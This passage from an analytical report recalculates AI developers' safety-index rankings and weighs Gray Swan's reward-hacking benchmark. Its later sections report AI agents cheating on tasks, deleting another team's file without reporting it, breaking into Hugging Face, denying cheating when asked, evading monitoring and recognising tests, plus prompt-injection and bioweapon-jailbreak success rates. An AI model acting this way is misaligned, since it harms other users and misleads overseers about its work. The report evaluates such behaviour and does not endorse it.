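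### Where the comparison breaks down

LSEG's data cover about 17,000 companies, while the Future of Life Institute grades nine. Rankings within such a small group are unstable, as the two water companies showed. It is also nearly impossible to test whether the grades predict later harm, because with nine companies the correlation would have to exceed about 0.67 to be statistically significant at the usual 5% level. If the true correlation were 0.1, a researcher would need nearly 800 companies to have a good chance of detecting it.

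Even a much larger group wouldn't help without a common measure of harm. Researchers testing KLD could count pounds of toxic chemicals because the law made factories report them. Nobody has an equivalent figure for AI developers. The number of times a company lost control of an agent might become one, but only if companies agreed on what to count and outsiders could check it. The catastrophes that worry people most also have no precedent, so there are no past cases from which to judge how much weight a warning sign deserves.

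RepRisk's central rule, to ignore what companies say, would be particularly hard to apply to AI developers. RepRisk can follow it because regulators, courts, unions and local newspapers regularly publish information about mines and factories. Most of what outsiders know about AI model testing comes from the developers' own system cards and risk reports. A grader who excluded those would lose Anthropic's account of its four missed requirements in 2024 and OpenAI's results for Astra, and would be left mostly with lawsuits and leaks.

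MSCI and RepRisk repeat allegations without verifying them, partly because there are so many. A scorecard for AI developers covers far fewer companies and might have to deal with only a few dozen serious events a year. Its staff could read the court documents, put the same questions to each company, and publish the answers with the grade, which would be impractical for raters that cover thousands of companies.

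## How does the ranking change when conduct outweighs written policy?

The Future of Life Institute weights all six domains of its index equally. It publishes a grade for each domain, so anyone who thinks conduct should count for more can recalculate the ranking. The institute offers no alternative rankings, so the recalculated scores below are this report's own, based on the latest edition, Summer 2026.

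These are the domain grades, with their values on the American grade-point scale for the three domains used in the calculations:

| Company | Safety Frameworks | Current Harms | Risk Assessment | Existential Safety | Governance | Information Sharing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | B- (2.7) | B- (2.7) | C+ (2.3) | D+ | B | B+ |
| OpenAI | C+ (2.3) | C (2.0) | C+ (2.3) | D+ | C | B- |
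| Google DeepMind | C (2.0) | C (2.0) | C+ (2.3) | D | C- | B- |
| Meta | C- (1.7) | D- (0.7) | D+ (1.3) | F | D+ | D+ |
| Z.ai | D- (0.7) | C- (1.7) | F (0) | F | F | D |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- (0.7) | C- (1.7) | F (0) | F | D- | D |
| xAI | D (1.0) | F (0) | D- (0.7) | F | F | D |
| DeepSeek | F (0) | D- (0.7) | F (0) | F | F | D- |
| Mistral | F (0) | F (0) | F (0) | F | F | D- |

The Safety Frameworks domain is the obvious measure of written policy, since all four of its indicators grade published documents. No domain measures conduct alone, but Current Harms is a reasonable starting point because the Future of Life Institute says it covers "demonstrated safety outcomes rather than commitments or processes", and it includes the indicators on major incidents and military use.

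### Moving weight from frameworks to current harms

Let *w* be the share of the weight that goes to Current Harms, with the rest going to Safety Frameworks:

score = (1 − *w*) × Safety Frameworks + *w* × Current Harms

If *w* is 0.25, for example, Meta scores 0.75 × 1.7 + 0.25 × 0.7 = 1.45. The nine companies score as follows:

| Company | *w* = 0 | *w* = 0.25 | *w* = 0.5 | *w* = 0.75 | *w* = 1 |
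|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.70 | 2.70 | 2.70 | 2.70 | 2.70 |
| OpenAI | 2.30 | 2.23 | 2.15 | 2.08 | 2.00 |
| Google DeepMind | 2.00 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| Meta | 1.70 | 1.45 | 1.20 | 0.95 | 0.70 |
| Z.ai | 0.70 | 0.95 | 1.20 | 1.45 | 1.70 |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.70 | 0.95 | 1.20 | 1.45 | 1.70 |
| xAI | 1.00 | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.00 |
| DeepSeek | 0.00 | 0.18 | 0.35 | 0.53 | 0.70 |
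| Mistral | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

Anthropic ranks first at every weight. OpenAI ranks second and Google DeepMind third until those two tie at *w* = 1.

The changes are all in fourth place or lower. xAI starts fifth but falls below Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud once *w*, the weight on conduct, passes 0.15, and below DeepSeek at about 0.59. Meta falls below Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud at 0.5, so it loses fourth place as soon as conduct outweighs policy.

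The two companies that gain most, Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud, have never published a safety framework, so the calculation has the earlier problem of rewarding companies that promise little. If their models do less harm, the companies deserve to gain. But four of the nine indicators in Current Harms are sets of benchmarks, and the institute credits Alibaba Cloud with "stronger-than-expected benchmark performance", so the gain may have little to do with the companies' own conduct.

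The widest gap between a real company's grades for text and conduct is one point, which is smaller than the gap for Corvane, the invented company with an A for its text and a D for its conduct. These small gaps partly explain why the top of the ranking is so stable, but they may also mean that the experts' general opinion of a company influenced both grades.

### How far to trust the crossing points

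The letters are imprecise because the institute appears to round scores down. For all nine companies, the six domain letters average less than the published overall score. Mistral's letters, for instance, average 0.12, but its overall score is 0.33. An F could therefore stand for any score from 0 to just under 0.7.

Allowing for this, the crossing points could lie anywhere in these ranges:

| Change in the ranking | Using the letters | Possible range of *w* |
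|---|---|---|
| xAI falls below Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud | 0.15 | 0 to 0.38 |
| Meta falls below Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud | 0.5 | 0.35 to 0.65 |
| xAI falls below DeepSeek | 0.59 | 0.23 to 1 |
| Google DeepMind catches OpenAI | 1 | Any weight, or never |

Anthropic ranks first at any weighting, because its unrounded score must be the highest in both domains. At equal weights, xAI ranks below Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud regardless of rounding. I wouldn't put much faith in the exact weights at which the other developers swap ranks.

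Using only two domains is also drastic, because it discards two thirds of the index. A milder option is to keep all six and raise the weight of Current Harms, which is now one sixth, or about 17%. We can recover a company's average in the other five domains by multiplying its overall score by six, subtracting its Current Harms grade and dividing by five. This gives Meta 1.44, xAI 0.78, Z.ai 0.72, Alibaba Cloud 0.70 and DeepSeek 0.42. xAI falls below DeepSeek when the weight of Current Harms reaches about 34%, and Meta falls below Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud at about 42%. Doubling the domain's current weight would therefore leave the ranking unchanged, though xAI and DeepSeek would be nearly tied.

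### Deductions and caps

A grader could leave the weights alone and use conduct only to lower a score, as LSEG's older rule for ESG ratings does by averaging in a lower controversies score. A stricter rule is a cap, under which no company can score above its conduct grade. With the institute's overall score as the main score and Current Harms as conduct, the results are:

| Company | Published score | LSEG's averaging rule | Cap |
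|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | 2.66 | 2.66 |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | 2.14 | 2.00 |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | 2.01 | 2.00 |
| Meta | 1.32 | 1.01 | 0.70 |
| Z.ai | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0.87 |
| xAI | 0.65 | 0.33 | 0.00 |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 | 0.47 | 0.47 |
| Mistral | 0.33 | 0.17 | 0.00 |

LSEG's rule changes the scores of several companies but swaps only xAI and DeepSeek in the ranking. That swap happens only if xAI's true Current Harms score is below 0.29, which an F doesn't guarantee. This calculation counts conduct twice because the overall score already includes Current Harms, but removing Current Harms from the overall score first leaves the order the same.

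The cap changes the ranking more. OpenAI and Google DeepMind tie for second place, Meta drops from fourth to sixth, and xAI joins Mistral at the bottom. Meta would keep fourth place if its D- were worth more than 0.88 points, which is possible.

A cap is attractive because it keeps good written policies from making up for serious harm. But it lets one domain decide the whole grade, which is a lot of weight for a domain that mixes benchmark results, watermarks and deaths. It also gives a company like xAI no reason to improve its testing or its framework, since its score would stay at zero until its Current Harms grade rose. I would use a cap only if the conduct grade were based on well-established events.

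### Judging conduct by testing instead

Risk Assessment is the other candidate for measuring conduct, since it grades the tests that companies have actually run.

Replacing Current Harms with this domain in the formula barely changes the ranking. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI keep the first five places in that order at every weight below 1, followed by Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud, with DeepSeek and Mistral last. At *w* = 1, the top three tie on 2.3 points and the four companies without a framework tie on zero.

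OpenAI and Anthropic tie at the top on letter grades. But the Future of Life Institute says OpenAI leads in Risk Assessment, so its unrounded score there must be higher than Anthropic's. With enough weight on Risk Assessment, OpenAI would overtake Anthropic, though we can't calculate how much from the letter grades.

For the companies in the middle, the ranking depends more on how conduct is measured than on how much weight it gets. If conduct gets all the weight, xAI ranks fifth when conduct is measured by testing and joint last when it is measured by current harms. Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud rank joint fourth on current harms but get an F for testing.

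A grader could also average the two domains. Meta would keep fourth place at every weight, and xAI would fall below Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud when conduct's share reached 0.375. This seems to me the fairest of these calculations, because skipping a test and causing harm are both conduct. However, the average combines two measures that give conflicting results for half of the companies.

### The incidents of summer 2026

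All these figures are based on evidence gathered up to 3 June 2026. They exclude the July break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents, Anthropic's disclosure that its models had breached three organisations, and the gap in Anthropic's biological weapons filters.

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Report Summer 2025* (2025) warned that its experts had finished scoring in early July, before they could take account of the release of Grok 4, which xAI launched without a system card. An index published twice a year will often miss the event that readers most want assessed.

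In the published index, OpenAI leads Google DeepMind by 0.27 points, and Current Harms counts for one sixth of the overall score. The summer's incidents would have to lower OpenAI's grade in that domain by 1.62 points, from a C to an F, for Google DeepMind to overtake it. In the two-domain calculation with equal weights, a drop of one step, from a C to a C-, would produce a tie.

Anthropic has a wider margin. With the two domains weighted equally, its Current Harms grade would have to fall from a B- to a D+ for OpenAI to take first place, assuming OpenAI's grade stayed the same. OpenAI's grade would presumably change, though, because the more serious of the summer's incidents involved its agents.

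### Why did xAI fall from fourth to seventh?

xAI fell from fourth in the Winter 2025 edition to seventh in the summer edition. Between the two editions, the institute added indicators on major incidents and military use, and Grok produced millions of sexualised images. xAI may have fallen because the index gave more weight to conduct.

The domain grades from the Future of Life Institute don't support this very well:

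| Domain | xAI in winter 2025 | xAI in summer 2026 | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk Assessment | D | D- | −0.3 |
| Current Harms | F | F | 0 |
| Safety Frameworks | D+ | D | −0.3 |
| Existential Safety | F | F | 0 |
| Governance and Accountability | D | F | −1.0 |
| Information Sharing | C | D | −1.0 |

Both new indicators are in Current Harms, where xAI already had an F. xAI's largest losses were in governance and information sharing. An F could have stood for almost 0.7 points in winter and none in summer, so Current Harms might still have lowered xAI's overall score by up to 0.12 points. But the overall score fell by 0.52, from 1.17 to 0.65, and xAI would still be seventh if the 0.12 points were added back.

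The new indicators might have had a larger effect than this. Perhaps xAI's grade for Current Harms would have risen without them, or they helped its competitors. Z.ai's grade in that domain rose from a D to a C-. But Meta climbed from sixth place to fourth even though its Current Harms grade fell from a D+ in the Future of Life Institute's winter grades to a D-. Meta gained in every other domain except Existential Safety, where it got an F both times.

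Another possible explanation for xAI's fall is that it didn't answer the institute's survey, for the first time since the first edition. Answering is itself an indicator, but not answering may hurt a company's grade more by giving the experts less to credit on other indicators. Of the survey's 35 questions, 16 are about whistleblowing, which accounts for three of the four governance indicators. A company that doesn't answer can therefore get a lower grade even if nothing inside the company has changed.

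The Future of Life Institute's panel also changed, from eight reviewers in winter to seven in summer. The seven included one new member, so at least two had left. Not every reviewer grades every domain, so one strict or lenient newcomer could noticeably change an average. DeepSeek lost 0.55 points, slightly more than xAI, so the summer panel may have been stricter with weaker companies in general.

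The winter ranks meant little because only 0.19 points separated xAI in fourth place from Alibaba Cloud in eighth. xAI had to lose only slightly more than 0.3 points to fall below Alibaba Cloud's summer score.

The argument that conduct should have lowered xAI's rank is stronger for the winter edition. If we give Safety Frameworks and Current Harms equal weight in that edition, Meta scores 1.3, Z.ai 0.85 and xAI 0.65, so xAI would already have ranked below both. It came fourth largely because of its C for information sharing, the same grade that Google DeepMind got. When the sexualised images then appeared in January, xAI's grade for current harms was already the lowest possible.

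### A ranking based on how models behave

Another approach is to ignore the companies' grades and test their models. The security startup Gray Swan launched its tracker on 1 December 2026 with reports on 78 models.

Gray Swan's reward-hacking benchmark is the closest to a test of honest behaviour. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes how Gray Swan runs each model as an agent in 25 scenarios across 11 simulated environments, repeating each variant five times. A model cheats if it tampers with the scorer, reaches the goal in a way that defeats its purpose, or crosses a boundary it should respect. In one scenario, an agent that had to free up space in a storage area shared by several teams deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using, and finished without reporting the deletion.

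These results combine figures from Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* with those that iAfrica reported:

| Model | Company | Rate of cheating | Company's place in the institute's index |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% | 2 |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% | 2 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% | 1 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google DeepMind | 8.0% | 3 |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google DeepMind | 18.6% | 3 |
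| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% | 7 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google DeepMind | 62.8% | 3 |

If we judge each company by its best model in the table, the order is OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI. The institute's order is the same except that it puts Anthropic above OpenAI. The study of the White House commitments also ranked OpenAI above Anthropic. If we judge by the worst model, Google DeepMind falls below xAI. A company ranking based on these results would therefore need a rule for choosing which model to count, and that rule could easily affect the ranking more than the weights did above. Counting the most widely used model would make sense for measuring harm to the public, but the companies rarely publish usage figures.

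OpenAI's lead over Anthropic is also too small to mean much. The score is the average over 25 scenarios, so a model that always cheated in one scenario and never in the others would score 4%. The gap between GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 is 3.3 percentage points, so a single scenario could account for it.

The two organisations' most interesting disagreement is over Z.ai. Its models were among the worst for reward hacking, but the institute gave the company a C- for current harms, which is largely why it overtook Meta in the calculations above. The two organisations tested different behaviour, and probably different models, months apart. Still, the conclusion that Z.ai behaves better than Meta may depend on which tests are used.

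Other benchmarks in the tracker give different rankings. Gray Swan also found that single attempts to get help with a biological weapon succeeded 2.9% of the time against GPT-6.2 Astra and 6.2% against Gemini 4 Neon. Google's newer models did best on prompt injection, for which Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* reports attacker success rates of 64.7% against Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro and 94.3% against Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL. The institute's index does not grade Moonshot or Nvidia.

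### Does a low rate of cheating mean a careful company?

OpenAI's result seems surprising given its record in 2026. In July, its agents broke into Hugging Face during an evaluation, which Fortune (2026) described as reward hacking. Less than five months later, a newer OpenAI model had the lowest rate of reward hacking in Gray Swan's test.

Both findings could be accurate. OpenAI had strong reasons to train this behaviour out of its models after July, and may have succeeded. But the setting also matters. When the UK's AI Security Institute tested five frontier models on cybersecurity tasks that summer, all five cheated and most denied it when asked (Constantin, 2026, *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*). Gray Swan's scenarios are ordinary tasks, and a model that behaves well on those may still cheat during a difficult attack. It may also behave well because it recognises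 the test. GPT-6.2 Astra was better than its predecessor at evading monitoring in some of OpenAI's own tests, so a low rate of observed cheating may understate the actual rate.

Even a reliable result wouldn't tell a grader how well OpenAI contained its agents or how quickly it told Hugging Face.

Gray Swan has commercial ties to the companies it ranks. It sells testing to developers and advertises it under the title *The Evaluation Frontier Labs Trust Before They Ship*. The company says in its *Latest News* that every major frontier lab trusts it and that its platform is used by Anthropic and OpenAI. Their models took the top seven places for reward hacking. Zico Kolter, Gray Swan's co-founder and chief scientist, sits on OpenAI's board, according to PulseAugur's *Gray Swan tackles AI security risks with advanced red teaming tools*.

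Gray Swan says it pays for the public evaluations itself and controls the findings, and some evidence suggests that it doesn't simply favor its partners. It developed 12 of the benchmarks with Nvidia, then published a prompt-injection result that ranked an Nvidia model last. The company also suggests that every major lab is a customer, which would put customers at both the top and the bottom of the ranking.

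Customers could have an advantage even if the scoring is unbiased. Gray Swan keeps its benchmark questions private so that developers can't train on them, but a developer that pays for its attack testing before a release can fix weaknesses that similar attacks reveal. That would make the model safer, but it might raise the model's score by more than it improved the model's behaviour elsewhere. Gray Swan could help readers judge this by stating next to each result whether the developer had bought testing for that model.
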